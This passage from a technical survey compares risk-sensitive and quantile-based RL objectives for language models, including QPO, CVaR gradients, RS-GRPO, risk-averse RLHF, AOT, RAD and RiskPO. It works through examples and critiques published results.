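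Extrapolating further, by setting TEA's target N to 512 instead of 128, reduced its lead on the best of 512 from 1.52 points to 0.46. The target therefore controls how strongly TEA favours the tail, and its best value isn't necessarily the number of samples users will draw.

### When the tail is not Gaussian

Li and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption on 500 prompts by fitting reward quantiles between the 80th and 99th percentiles. The median R² was 0.98, and at least 82% of prompts had an R² of 0.95 or more. But best-of-128 puts 72% of its weight above the 99th percentile, outside the range of the fit.

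TEA's estimate is biased when the reward tail has a different shape from the one its formula assumes. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the formula predicts a best-of-128 reward of 1.07, which is impossible, while the true value is 0.99. It overvalues spread because it assumes a long tail that extends past the maximum reward. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the formula predicts 5.1 while the true value is 5.4, so it undervalues the rarest responses. More training samples per prompt would reduce the noise in μ and σ but would not remove this bias.

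Right-or-wrong rewards are harder to handle. Once a quarter of the sampled answers to a question are correct, every reward in the top quarter is 1 and every answer gets a weight of zero, so the question no longer contributes to training. Li and colleagues leave such rewards, and tails of other shapes, to future work.

### Exponential utility

Another way to move between the mean and the maximum is to average an exponential of the reward. The exponential utility of a policy is

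(1/b) · log E[exp(b·r)].

As b approaches zero it becomes the mean, and as b grows it approaches the highest reward the policy can produce. A negative b emphasises the worst rewards instead. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use a positive b in a method called RS-GRPO. It gives response i the advantage

A_i = (1/b) · [exp(b·r_i)/M − 1],

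where M is the group average of exp(b·r).

With b = 2, policy B from the earlier examples, which scores 1.0 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 otherwise, has a utility of 0.67. This is above both its mean of 0.52 and policy A's constant 0.6, so the objective favours risk. The formula for exponential utility also appears in the solution of ordinary RLHF, where β log Z is the highest penalised reward that any policy can reach from a given reference. Exponential utility equals β log Z when β = 1/b and the reference is the current policy. It measures how good the policy would become after exponential reweighting, much as max@k does for best-of-k selection.

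Exponential utility is still not a quantile-weighted objective. Doubling every reward doubles every quantile, and so doubles any weighted average of them, but it can more than double the exponential utility. For example, if a policy succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise scores zero, its exponential utility with b = 2 is 0.25 when success earns 1 and 0.92 when success earns 2, nearly four times as much. A response's weight depends on the size of its reward as well as its rank, so no fixed weight function φ(u) can reproduce it.

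Exponential utility and quantile-weighted objectives no longer differ when rewards are always 0 or 1. Exponential utility is then (1/b)·log(1 + p(eᵇ − 1)), where p is the success rate. For b = 2, a quantile-weighted objective whose weight rises from 0.43 at u = 0 to 3.19 at u = 1 gives the same values. Jiang and colleagues' experiments on language models used only such rewards, so they don't test how exponential utility differs from quantile-weighted objectives.

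### Results up to 1,024 samples

Jiang and colleagues argue for RS-GRPO on the grounds that a pretrained model may start close to a mediocre solution. In their example, a policy chooses among 100 options and starts out concentrated around one worth 0.6, while the best is worth 1.0. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, while training with b of 4 or more reached 1.0. They prove that an ordinary gradient step can make the best option less likely when another option is also better than average. A large enough b prevents this, but raising b beyond some point slows progress.

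They trained five language models on mathematics and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on five competition benchmarks, and 32 on a sixth, MATH500. Each pair in the table gives pass@1, then pass@32, for one of three of the models, averaged over all six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7%, 30.5% | 21.4%, 37.5% | 21.3%, 42.0% |
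| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9%, 28.7% | 26.6%, 45.3% | 28.6%, 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8%, 38.4% | 27.7%, 48.1% | 30.3%, 53.1% |

With more than 256 samples, GRPO fell behind the untrained version of each of these models, the same reversal that Wang and Ying found for images, while RS-GRPO stayed ahead. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, RS-GRPO also fell behind the untrained model at large budgets, although it did better than GRPO.

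Methods that target pass@k directly sometimes gave better coverage than RS-GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two of them beat it on pass@32, with 49.8% and 51.0%, but scored about two points lower on pass@1. With the 1.5B model, PKPO did worse than GRPO on both measures, scoring 16.7% on pass@1 and 36.6% on pass@32. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to PKPO's lack of negative advantages, which they say made the policy lose its variety quickly.

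### How far rare samples dominate a step

With right-or-wrong rewards, these objectives differ only in how much weight they give to a small rise in the success rate on easy and hard questions. The table sets this weight to 1 for a question that the model answers correctly half the time. For QUPO, T = 16 and α = −0.5.

| Objective | Success rate 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
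| Exponential utility, b = 2 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.62 |
| MaxRL and TailRL, first 16 terms | 7.4 | 4.1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| QUPO | 15 | 7.1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Pass@16 | 28,000 | 6,700 | 1 | almost 0 |

Pass@16 alone gives almost no gradient on questions that the model already answers correctly half the time. The mixtures and exponential utility keep a useful gradient on these questions because they include the mean or stay close to it. This may be why the QUPO run learned its training task better than the run with only the best-of-16 term.

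The objectives fall in a similar order for graded rewards. The group of eight responses used earlier to compare rank advantages has rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. After centring, the top response has 45% of the positive weight under the mean, 62% under exponential utility with b = 2, 74% under TailRL, 88% under best-of-four and 100% under TEA.

If the reward model mistakenly gives the top response 6.0 instead of 1.2, that response receives all the positive weight under all of these objectives. Its advantage becomes 9 times as large under the mean, 16 times under TailRL and 19 times under best-of-four, but less than 6 times under exponential utility. RS-GRPO divides by the group average of exp(b·r), which the outlier also raises, so no advantage in a group of n can exceed (n − 1)/b. TailRL and QUPO have no such limit unless the reward is bounded or the developer clips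 the advantages. Wang and Ying clipped them at 5.

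## How risk-sensitive reinforcement learning optimises quantiles and tail averages

Best-of-k objectives reward a policy for its best responses. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning developed around applications in finance, healthcare and robotics, where bad outcomes matter most. Its algorithms can optimise any single quantile or the average of a lower tail, and they extend to tasks in which an agent makes many decisions and receives rewards along the way.

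### Tracking a quantile while the policy changes

A single response gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the mean reward. The gradient of a quantile depends on where the quantile lies, which one response cannot reveal and which shifts with every change to the policy. Jiang, Hu and Peng (2022), in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with two updates that run side by side. Their algorithm, QPO, keeps a running estimate q of the τ-quantile, called the tracker here. After a response y with reward r, the updates are

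q ← q + b · (τ − 1{r ≤ q})

θ ← θ − c · 1{r ≤ q} · ∇log π(y|x),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, b and c are step sizes, and 1{r ≤ q} equals 1 if r is at most q and 0 otherwise.

With τ = 0.1 and b = 0.01, the tracker q rises by 0.001 after a response that scores above it and falls by 0.009 after one that scores at or below it. These changes balance when 10% of responses score at or below q, so q settles at the 10% quantile. The policy update makes responses that score at or below q less likely, so more responses score above q and q rises.

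The policy has to change more slowly than the tracker, so the ratio c/b must shrink to zero during training. The tracker can then converge to the quantile of a nearly fixed policy. Gilbert used the same two-speed design in 2016 in a quantile version of Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a value for each action. He tested it on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*. *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) extends QPO and adds rates of convergence.

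Jiang and colleagues prove that QPO reaches the global optimum if the quantile is a strictly concave function of the parameters. (The paper writes "convex", but the proof uses the inequality for concave functions.) Neural networks do not generally satisfy this condition, so the theorem offers little assurance for them. The experiments used small networks. In one experiment, every policy had a mean reward of zero, and policies differed only in the spread of their rewards. Ordinary policy gradients and PPO did not improve the 10% quantile, while QPO and its PPO variant raised it substantially. In stock trading, both also achieved a higher 30% quantile of returns than an ordinary policy gradient, with simulated prices and with real ones from the Dow Jones index.

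The tracker's slowness is a practical obstacle for language models. The quantile usually differs from prompt to prompt, and a tracker that starts 0.5 too low and rises by 0.001 per response needs at least 500 responses to reach it. Few training runs sample one prompt that often. A developer can share one tracker across prompts, which pools their rewards, or estimate the quantile from each sampled group, which is noisy.

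### No signal away from the threshold

QPO gives a response just below the tracker the same effective reward as a disastrous one, because it optimises a single quantile. If the 10% quantile is 0.5, for example, raising responses' rewards from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the quantile unchanged.

A quantile objective can also be too sensitive to small changes in probability near its threshold. If a policy scores 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, its 10% quantile is 0 when p is 10.1% and 1 when p is 9.9%. A small error in estimating p can then change the estimated quantile from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0.

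Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, replace the quantile with an average over a short band of levels just below it:

(1/β′) ∫ Q(u) du, for u from τ − β′ to τ.

Here β′ is the width of the band and is unrelated to the KL coefficient β. With τ = 0.1 and β′ = 0.05, the objective for the policy above rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its failure rate falls from 10% to 5%. It is still flat above 10%, so smoothing helps a policy already near the target but not one that fails 30% of the time. As the band widens from zero to β′ = τ, the objective moves from the pure quantile to the average of all quantiles up to τ, which is CVaR.

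The algorithm learns an unknown environment with a finite number of states and narrows the band as it gathers data. The bound on its total shortfall from the best policy contains the term exp(τ/ρ), where ρ measures how close any policy comes to a jump like the one at 10%. With τ = 0.1, this term is about 22,000 when ρ = 0.01 and about 3 × 10^43 when ρ = 0.001. The paper also proves that computing a quantile of the total reward exactly is intractable in general, even for a fixed policy in an environment with two states and one action. Sampling avoids that problem but gives only an approximate answer.

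### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula and the CVaR gradient

Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2000 threshold formula, which turned CVaR into ordinary RLHF with a capped reward, also gives a policy gradient. The expression t − E[max(t − r, 0)]/α is flat at its maximum, where t is the α-quantile q, so small changes in t have no first-order effect. Differentiating with respect to the policy with t held fixed at q therefore gives the CVaR gradient from earlier, which weights responses at or below q by (r − q)/α and all others by zero.

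The slope of the same expression in t, estimated from one response, is (α − 1{r < t})/α. This matches QPO's tracker except for the factor 1/α and the treatment of ties, so the two algorithms find the threshold in the same way. They differ in how they weight responses below it. The table shows each response's weight when the target level is 10%, the 10% quantile is 0.5 and the 5% quantile is 0.4.

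| Reward | QPO | Smoothed quantile, β′ = 0.05 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| 0.3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.45 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CVaR gives the most weight to the worst responses. Its two updates also both perform gradient ascent on a single function of t and the policy. QPO's two updates are not the gradient of any one function, which is why QPO depends on running them at different speeds.

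Moghimi and Ku extend the approach to all spectral risk measures, which are mixtures of CVaRs at different levels. Their algorithm alternates between computing the thresholds from the current reward distribution and finding the best policy with those thresholds fixed. The objective never falls between rounds, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum. In the earlier three-reward example, it would start with a threshold of 0.5 and stay there, although a threshold of 1 leads to a better policy.

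### Too few samples in the tail

In a batch of 64 responses, an average of 3.2 fall in the worst 5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7. In 4% of batches no response falls below the true threshold, and in 16% at most one does. If the algorithm takes the threshold from the batch itself, the fourth-lowest reward becomes q and gets a weight of zero, so only the three lowest-reward responses contribute to the update. A batch needs 1,280 responses to have 64 in the tail on average. A group of eight responses to one prompt has a 66% chance of having none in the worst 5%.

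If rewards are Gaussian, estimating the average of the worst 5% (the CVaR) to a given accuracy takes about six times as many samples as estimating the mean. If training shifts the mean of the Gaussian and the threshold is known exactly, the CVaR gradient has about 20 times the variance of the ordinary gradient, so a batch of 64 responses provides about as much information as three would under the mean objective.

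### When the best action depends on past rewards

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 in the first step, with equal probability. In the second step, it chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The objective is the 30% quantile of the total reward.

| Choice in the second step | Possible totals | 30% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Always the certain reward | 1, 2 | 1 |
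| Always the gamble | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Gamble only after receiving 0 | 0, 2 (half the time), 3 | 2 |

The best policy depends on the reward already collected. An agent that has collected 1 can reach a total of 2 without gambling, while an agent that has collected nothing can reach 2 only by gambling. Under the mean objective, past reward would not matter, because the gamble adds 1.5 on average regardless of the reward collected so far.

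Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for tasks of fixed length, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the reward collected so far. They find this policy by binary search over thresholds. For each threshold, they solve the ordinary problem of maximising the probability of exceeding it, then move the threshold up or down. With total rewards between 0 and 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, this takes about ten rounds. Moghimi and Ku describe the matching result for CVaR, where adding the collected reward to the state turns the search for a policy at a fixed threshold into an ordinary problem.

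The example also shows that quantile objectives are inconsistent over time. If the agent reaches the second step with nothing and applies the 30% quantile to what remains, it abandons the plan that was best at the start and takes the certain 1, because the gamble's 30% quantile is 0. Gilbert and colleagues adopt what decision theorists call resolute choice, in which the agent computes the plan once, at the start, and sticks to it.

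### Static and nested risk

A static risk objective applies the risk measure once, to the distribution of the total reward. A nested objective applies it at every step, working backwards from the end. Suppose the risk measure is the average of the worst half of outcomes, and a coin flip leads to one of two branches. The first branch ends in a total of 0 or 4 and the second in 2 or 6, each with equal probability. The four totals are equally likely, so the static value is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The nested calculation first applies the measure within each branch, which gives 0 and 2, and then applies it to those two values, which gives 0.

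The nested objective is more cautious because it counts only the bad outcomes at each step, which here leaves the worst quarter of all outcomes. An agent offered a guaranteed 0.5 instead would refuse it under the static objective and accept it under the nested one. The nested value also depends on when the uncertainty resolves. If the first step alone decided among the same four totals, the nested value would be 1.

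Nested objectives avoid inconsistency over time and allow step-by-step planning, but their values are hard to interpret. Static objectives are easy to interpret but require the extended state. Moghimi and Ku warn against the common shortcut of learning the distribution of future rewards and choosing the action with the best risk measure at each step, because it optimises neither objective.

### Learning a risk-averse policy from preferences

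Learning from human feedback is harder still, because people compare whole trajectories instead of rewarding each step. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) show in *RA-PbRL* that both kinds of objective can still work with a single reward for the whole trajectory, provided the policy may depend on the full history. Their algorithm keeps a set of environment models and reward functions that fit the data so far, and discards policies that cannot be optimal under any of them. It then runs the two remaining policies whose values might differ most, and a person judges which of the resulting trajectories is better.

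The theoretical results concern regret, the total shortfall of the policies that the algorithm tries. For both objectives, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the average shortfall per comparison tends to zero. For CVaR, the static bound is proportional to 1/α, so it is eight times as large at α = 0.05 as at α = 0.4. The nested bound also grows as the least-visited states become rarer, because a nested objective can depend on what happens in a rare state, and the learner has to reach that state to find out. If a policy reaches some state once in 10,000 episodes, part of the bound is 100 times larger. Zhao and colleagues prove that in some environments no algorithm can avoid such a dependence.

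The experiments are small. In an environment with four states, three actions and six steps, *RA-PbRL* had lower regret than a risk-neutral method and an earlier risk-averse one, and did better at larger α. The second experiment used 10,000 preferences, which a program generated from the true reward, to train a simulated robot to run. Neither experiment involved human judges or language models. The theory assumes that reward is linear in known features of the trajectory.

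The paper's motivating case is text that harms only a minority of users, because an average can hide that harm. But its model gives each trajectory one reward that all judges share. The tail it optimises contains low-reward trajectories, so the method would not detect a response that most people like and a few find harmful.

### What changes for language models

Most of these difficulties disappear when a language model receives only one reward, at the end of its response. With no earlier rewards to track, a developer can treat the whole response as one action and apply the QPO or CVaR update to its log-probability. A history-dependent policy also requires nothing extra, since the model already conditions on everything written so far.

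Nested risk makes little sense here because adding a token to a text is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy's own sampling. If a developer still applied CVaR at every token, even at a mild level of α = 0.95, the objective could concentrate on less than one response in 100 billion over 500 tokens.

Token-level value estimates bring back some of these difficulties. PPO with a single final reward can give each token an advantage equal to that reward minus a critic's prediction at that point in the text, while GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage (*EVPO*, 2026). A critic trained on the raw reward predicts the mean, which is the wrong target for a tail objective. The remedy is to transform the final reward and train the critic on the result. In QPO's PPO variant, for instance, the critic predicts whether the final reward will fall at or below the tracker,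 so its target moves whenever the tracker does. Long responses make any critic harder to train, and *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues) cites unstable credit assignment over long chains of reasoning as a reason to apply PPO at the level of whole responses.

In multi-turn tasks, a user's reply or a tool's output is random, and rewards may arrive after each turn, so an agent may have reason to act differently depending on how much reward it has already received. The conversation usually contains enough information to work out this total, but a policy may learn faster if the developer supplies it.

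### Learning a distribution without optimising a quantile

Several recent methods for language models learn the distribution of future rewards but still maximise the mean. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict, for each possible next token, the distribution of final rewards if the reference model finishes the response. At generation time, it multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by the average of exp(z/β), where z is a reward drawn from the predicted distribution. This gives the exact optimum of ordinary RLHF.

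Suppose one token leads to completions that always score 0.6, and another leads to completions that score 1.0 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 otherwise. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are 3.32 and 3.85, so the method favours the second token even though its completions average 0.52 under the reference model. The same reweighting applies to all the later tokens, which raises the share of completions that score 1.0 from 40% to 77% and the mean score after the second token to 0.81, so favouring that token doesn't require a preference for risk. A method that compared only the reference model's average rewards would favour the first token.

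Because the predicted distribution does not depend on β, one trained network works for every penalty strength. Zhou and colleagues used a network with 1 billion parameters to guide a model with 70 billion, and on the GSM8K mathematics problems they report higher accuracy at lower KL divergence than two earlier methods that rely on average rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, however, the distribution reduces to a single success probability, which is also the mean, so the gain there comes from using that number correctly rather than from describing the outcomes more fully.

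*DisPPO*, presented at ICML in 2026, gives PPO a critic that predicts a range of outcomes at each step instead of one average. It reports better results than existing methods in mathematics, database queries, tool use and preference training, with a small training overhead. The quantiles in its name refer to what the critic learns. Averaging all of a critic's quantiles with equal weight gives the mean, so a quantile critic makes training risk-sensitive only if the policy update weights some quantiles more than others. *Start Classifying* (2026) states that it changes how the critic represents values but keeps expected return as the policy's objective.

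Other methods reshape the distribution. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) contracts the lower tail of token-level value distributions and expands the upper tail, and *Beyond Scalar Critics* amplifies the tails when it computes advantages. *DFPO* (2026) subtracts each predicted quantile at one token from the same quantile at the next. These operations change the training signal at each token, but none is equivalent to maximising a chosen quantile of the finished response's reward. A developer who wants to do that still needs a threshold on the final reward, as in QPO or the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula.

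## Reducing the worst responses of language models

Developers mostly apply tail objectives to language models to reduce toxic or harmful text. Some methods control the tail of the responses to a single prompt, others the tail of the responses across a set of prompts, and others the tail of the total score for a group of questions.

### Training on the worst completions in a batch

Chaudhary and colleagues developed risk-averse RLHF to make GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early open models, continue hostile text in a friendlier way. The prompts are openings of movie reviews and online comments, and a fixed sentiment or toxicity classifier supplies the reward. The method pools one completion per prompt, so its tail consists largely of completions to the most hostile prompts.

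A policy that trains only on failures may never learn what a good completion looks like. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start from a model fine-tuned on positive text and train on the whole batch for an initial period. They then reduce the share of the batch they train on at a constant rate until it reaches the target fraction.

The risk-averse model reportedly scored higher than ordinary RLHF both on the most hostile prompts and across all prompts. Ordinary RLHF aims to maximize the average score, so its lower average suggests that its training had stalled or that the two runs moved different distances from the reference model. In two published movie-review examples, ordinary RLHF scored −1.50 and −2.84, while the risk-averse model scored 0.69 and 0.29. But the risk-averse model's completions do not always fit the prompt. One prompt is a review that calls a film awful and breaks off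 at the acting, which the model then describes as fantastic. A sentiment classifier rewards this reversal even though a reader would find it odd.

### One model with an adjustable risk level

A developer using risk-averse RLHF must choose the tail fraction α before training. Liu and colleagues instead train a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the risk level when generating text. Their objective controls the distribution of responses to each prompt separately. During training, each prompt comes with a random α, and a second network predicts the threshold η(x, α) below which a response counts as part of the tail. Both networks are trained to maximise the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression from the previous section, applied to the reward minus the KL penalty and averaged over prompts and risk levels. Training the threshold network on one prompt also updates its predictions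 for others, which avoids the slow updates of a separate threshold tracker for each prompt.

The model stores five sets of adjustments to its attention weights, and a small network converts α into a mixture of the five. This adds about 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time. Putting α in the prompt instead made the model harder to control.

Liu and colleagues trained at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, on movie reviews, toxic prompts and a safety dataset. The table gives the safety results. A learned cost model scores harmlessness, and higher scores are better. The columns show the average score of the worst 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of responses.

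| Training | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, a separate model for each column | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches four separately trained ones, but so does the single model trained at α = 0.1. Its results are within 0.1 of the adjustable model's in every column, and the standard deviation across seeds is about 0.2. On this task, caution makes almost no difference to results even for the worst 80%, so a developer could train one cautious model without the adjustable setting. The comparison does not include an ordinary RLHF baseline or report the plain mean, though the last column is the closest substitute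 for the mean.

The movie reviews seem to give a better reason for an adjustable model, which scores 0.90 on the worst 80% of reviews, against 0.79 for the model trained at α = 0.1. However, some of the published numbers on this task are inconsistent. For the model trained at α = 0.9, the worst 60% of reviews average 0.69 and the worst 80% average 0.89. The scores are probabilities, so the additional reviews can average at most 1, and the worst 80% should average no more than 0.77. Separate evaluation samples and the large spread across seeds, about 0.25, might explain the discrepancy, but they also make the 0.11 gap between the adjustable model and the α = 0.1 model unreliable.

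Gemma 4 31B, an independent language model, also judged the responses. On the safety task, it preferred the separately trained models' responses to the adjustable model's 52% to 56% of the time. This is a check on the cost model, but a win rate compares typical responses and does not measure how bad the worst ones are.

As the first section showed, when the KL penalty is part of the tail average, as it is here, different settings of the dial can produce different behaviour only because of the network's limits or incomplete training. The effects of these settings may therefore change with a larger model or longer training.

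### Turning a quantile target into a reward

A user may find it easier to set a standard, such as at least 95% of responses reaching a certain safety score, than to choose a risk level. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces Quantile-Guided Alignment for such requests. The user specifies an improvement at one or more quantiles of one or more rewards, and the method enforces it by adding terms to the RLHF reward.

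The definition of a quantile suggests how such a term can work. Apart from a boundary case, requiring the τ-quantile to be at least c is the same as requiring that at most a fraction τ of responses score below c. That fraction is an average over responses, so a Lagrange multiplier λ can add the constraint to the reward:

r(x, y) + λ · 1{r(x, y) ≥ c}.

A response that reaches c gets a bonus of λ. The developer raises λ when too many responses fall short of c and lowers it, but never below zero, when fewer fall short than the target allows. For a fixed λ, this is ordinary RLHF with the bonus added to the reward.

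In the first section's example, where good answers score 1.0 and bad ones 0.2, ordinary RLHF with β = 0.5 raised the share of good answers from 40% to 77%. A 10% quantile of 1.0 requires 90% good answers. A bonus of 0.50 achieves this and raises the KL divergence from 0.28 to 0.55.

The threshold c stays fixed, so training does not have to track a moving quantile. With one λ for all prompts, the constraint applies to the pooled distribution, and a few hard prompts can account for all the bad responses it allows. Applying the constraint to each prompt requires a separate λ for each. Several rewards can each have their own bonus, but two constraints that each allow 5% of responses to fail allow up to 10% to fail at least one. The bonus is also the same for all responses below c, so the ordinary reward has to discourage the very worst ones.

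Wang and colleagues tested their method on conversation, where the rare failures of concern are harmful replies, and on code generation, where they are insecure programs. They report that the method significantly improved quality in the targeted tails without reducing overall performance.

### Improvement at every quantile

A developer who does not want to choose a quantile or a risk level can require a new model to be at least as good as a reference model at all of them. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance. One reward distribution dominates another if its quantile function is at least as high at every quantile level u. For costs, the safer distribution's quantile function is at least as low at every u. The example below compares two new models with a reference model, each with five equally likely responses.

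| Model | Costs, from lowest to highest | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 4.0 |
| C | 0, 1, 3, 4, 8 | 3.2 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 1, 14 | 3.0 |

Model C matches or improves on the reference at every position, so it is at least as good on the mean, the worst fifth and any other weighting of quantiles. Model D has the lowest average cost, but its worst response is worse than the reference's. A limit on average cost would therefore favour D, but requiring dominance over the reference would exclude it. In many pairs of distributions, such as C and D, neither dominates the other, so training needs a measure of how close one comes to dominating.

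Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, applied dominance to preference data. Their method, AOT, calculates log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for every preferred and every rejected response in a batch. It then sorts the two lists, matches the lowest value in one with the lowest in the other, and so on upwards. The loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ h(u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎),

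where u₍ᵢ₎ and v₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th lowest values for preferred and rejected responses. The function h penalises a small or negative gap, for instance through log(1 + exp(−βz)) for a gap z, where β is a separate coefficient that controls how sharply the penalty falls. Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. When h is convex, matching the sorted values is the cheapest way, so sorting is enough to compute the loss.

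Suppose three preferred responses have log-ratios of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.6, and the rejected responses to the same prompts have 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1. DPO would give the most weight to the first pair, where the rejected response has the higher log-ratio. AOT sorts each set and compares values of the same rank. Each preferred value is then 0.5 higher than its rejected counterpart, so AOT treats the three gaps equally. Because sorting ignores the original pairing, AOT can also be used when annotators have only marked individual responses as good or bad. Another version of AOT uses pairs and compares the trained model's preference margins with those of the reference model.

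Melnyk and colleagues report that AOT produces wider gaps than DPO and KTO, another preference method, at every percentile of a test set. An AOT-trained model based on Merlinite 7B also ranked among the best of its size on AlpacaEval in 2024. But AOT uses the distribution of log-ratios for existing responses across a dataset. It does not sample from the policy or examine the policy's worst outputs, so ordering those log-ratios does not limit how harmful a new response can be.

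### Dominance for safety costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply dominance to responses that the policy generates. They build on Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains separate models of helpfulness (the reward) and harm (the cost), then maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), replaces this limit with

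∫₀¹ w(u) · max(Q_ref(u) − Q_π(u), 0) du ≥ κ,

where Q_ref and Q_π are the cost quantiles of the reference model and the policy, pooled over prompts and responses. The weight w sets the risk measure. Equal weights correspond to the average cost, and a weight only on the highest costs corresponds to CVaR. Weights that rise linearly, exponentially or as a power of u lie between these extremes.

The constraint counts improvements but ignores deteriorations. With equal weights, model C in the example improves by 0.8 and model D by 1.8, so D meets a requirement of κ = 1 and C does not. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted risk falls by at least κ minus the weighted deterioration at other quantiles. A reduction of at least κ is therefore guaranteed only if the deterioration vanishes. They say this typically happens near convergence, but the constraint does not enforce it. Putting all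 the weight on the worst fifth removes the problem in this example, because C then improves by 2 and D by 0.

Training adds a safety bonus to the reward. A response receives part of the bonus for each quantile level whose cost is at least as high as the response's own cost. The published gradient formula omits the density that normally appears in the gradient of a quantile. For a single quantile, this changes only the step size, but with many quantiles it also changes their relative influence. If the levels have equal weights and all of them improve, the bonus depends on how a response ranks among the policy's own responses, not on the size of its cost. Training may then optimize a rank objective like those discussed earlier, which need not match the stated constraint.

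Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. The table gives averages over three seeds, with cost in arbitrary units. The last column gives wins and losses against Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged these comparisons.

| Training | Safe responses | Fall in average cost | Wins, losses on HarmBench |
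|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | 138.5 | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 147.1 | 38.0%, 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 126.8 | 28.6%, 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 147.9 | 28.0%, 19.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 95–96% | 135.9 | 30.4%, 20.7% |

The CVaR version produces unsafe responses 3% of the time, compared with 7% for Safe RLHF. Its tail-weighted cost falls by 139.8 from the reference, while the published differences imply a fall of about 83 for Safe RLHF, but its average cost falls by less than Safe RLHF's. A tighter limit on average cost would presumably have lowered both the average and the tail, so the CVaR version seems to have changed the shape of the cost distribution. This makes it better evidence for a tail objective than a run that beat Safe RLHF on both measures would be.

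The CVaR version is also less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model, and its lead on HarmBench is well within the spread across seeds. The exponential and power versions are about as helpful as Safe RLHF and have clearer leads on HarmBench, though the number of seeds is small. HarmBench is the more independent test because the cost model used to measure the first two columns also guided training.

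### Bundles of right-or-wrong questions

Researchers have also proposed lower-tail objectives for reasoning, where the aim is to solve more problems. RiskPO, by Ren and colleagues, draws five questions at random, samples ten answers to each and forms ten bundles with one answer per question. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers, from zero to five. The objective weights the lowest 20% of bundle scores by 1.5, the middle 60% by 1 and the top 20% by zero. RiskPO tracks the two quantiles that separate these groups.

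If the thresholds are 2 and 3, bundles that score 0, 1 and 2 get advantages of −4, −2.5 and −1, and all higher scores get zero. Every answer in a bundle shares its advantage, so even a question that the model always fails affects training. But the advantages of its wrong answers differ only because of the other answers in their bundles, so they don't indicate which attempt came closest. The advantages are never positive, so training can only make these sampled answers less likely, which helps if some of the freed probability goes to a correct answer.

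Ren and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models for mathematics and code, and a 3-billion-parameter model for problems with images. Across six hard mathematics benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 46.7% with one answer per problem, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. About 70% of the lead over GRPO comes from two sets of 30 AIME problems, where RiskPO solved four more problems in each set. RiskPO also leads on AIME when results are averaged over many samples per problem. On two easier mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 68.3%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO and 67.8% for DAPO.

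Despite its tail weighting, RiskPO's stated objective has the same optimum as average accuracy. The questions in a bundle are independent random draws, and each contributes one answer, so the probability that any answer is correct equals the model's average accuracy. The bundle score then follows a binomial distribution that depends only on that average. For example, a model that always solves the same half of the questions has the same bundle distribution as one that solves every question half the time, so no weighting of the bundle quantiles can favour either model. The paper does not mention this consequence of random bundling.

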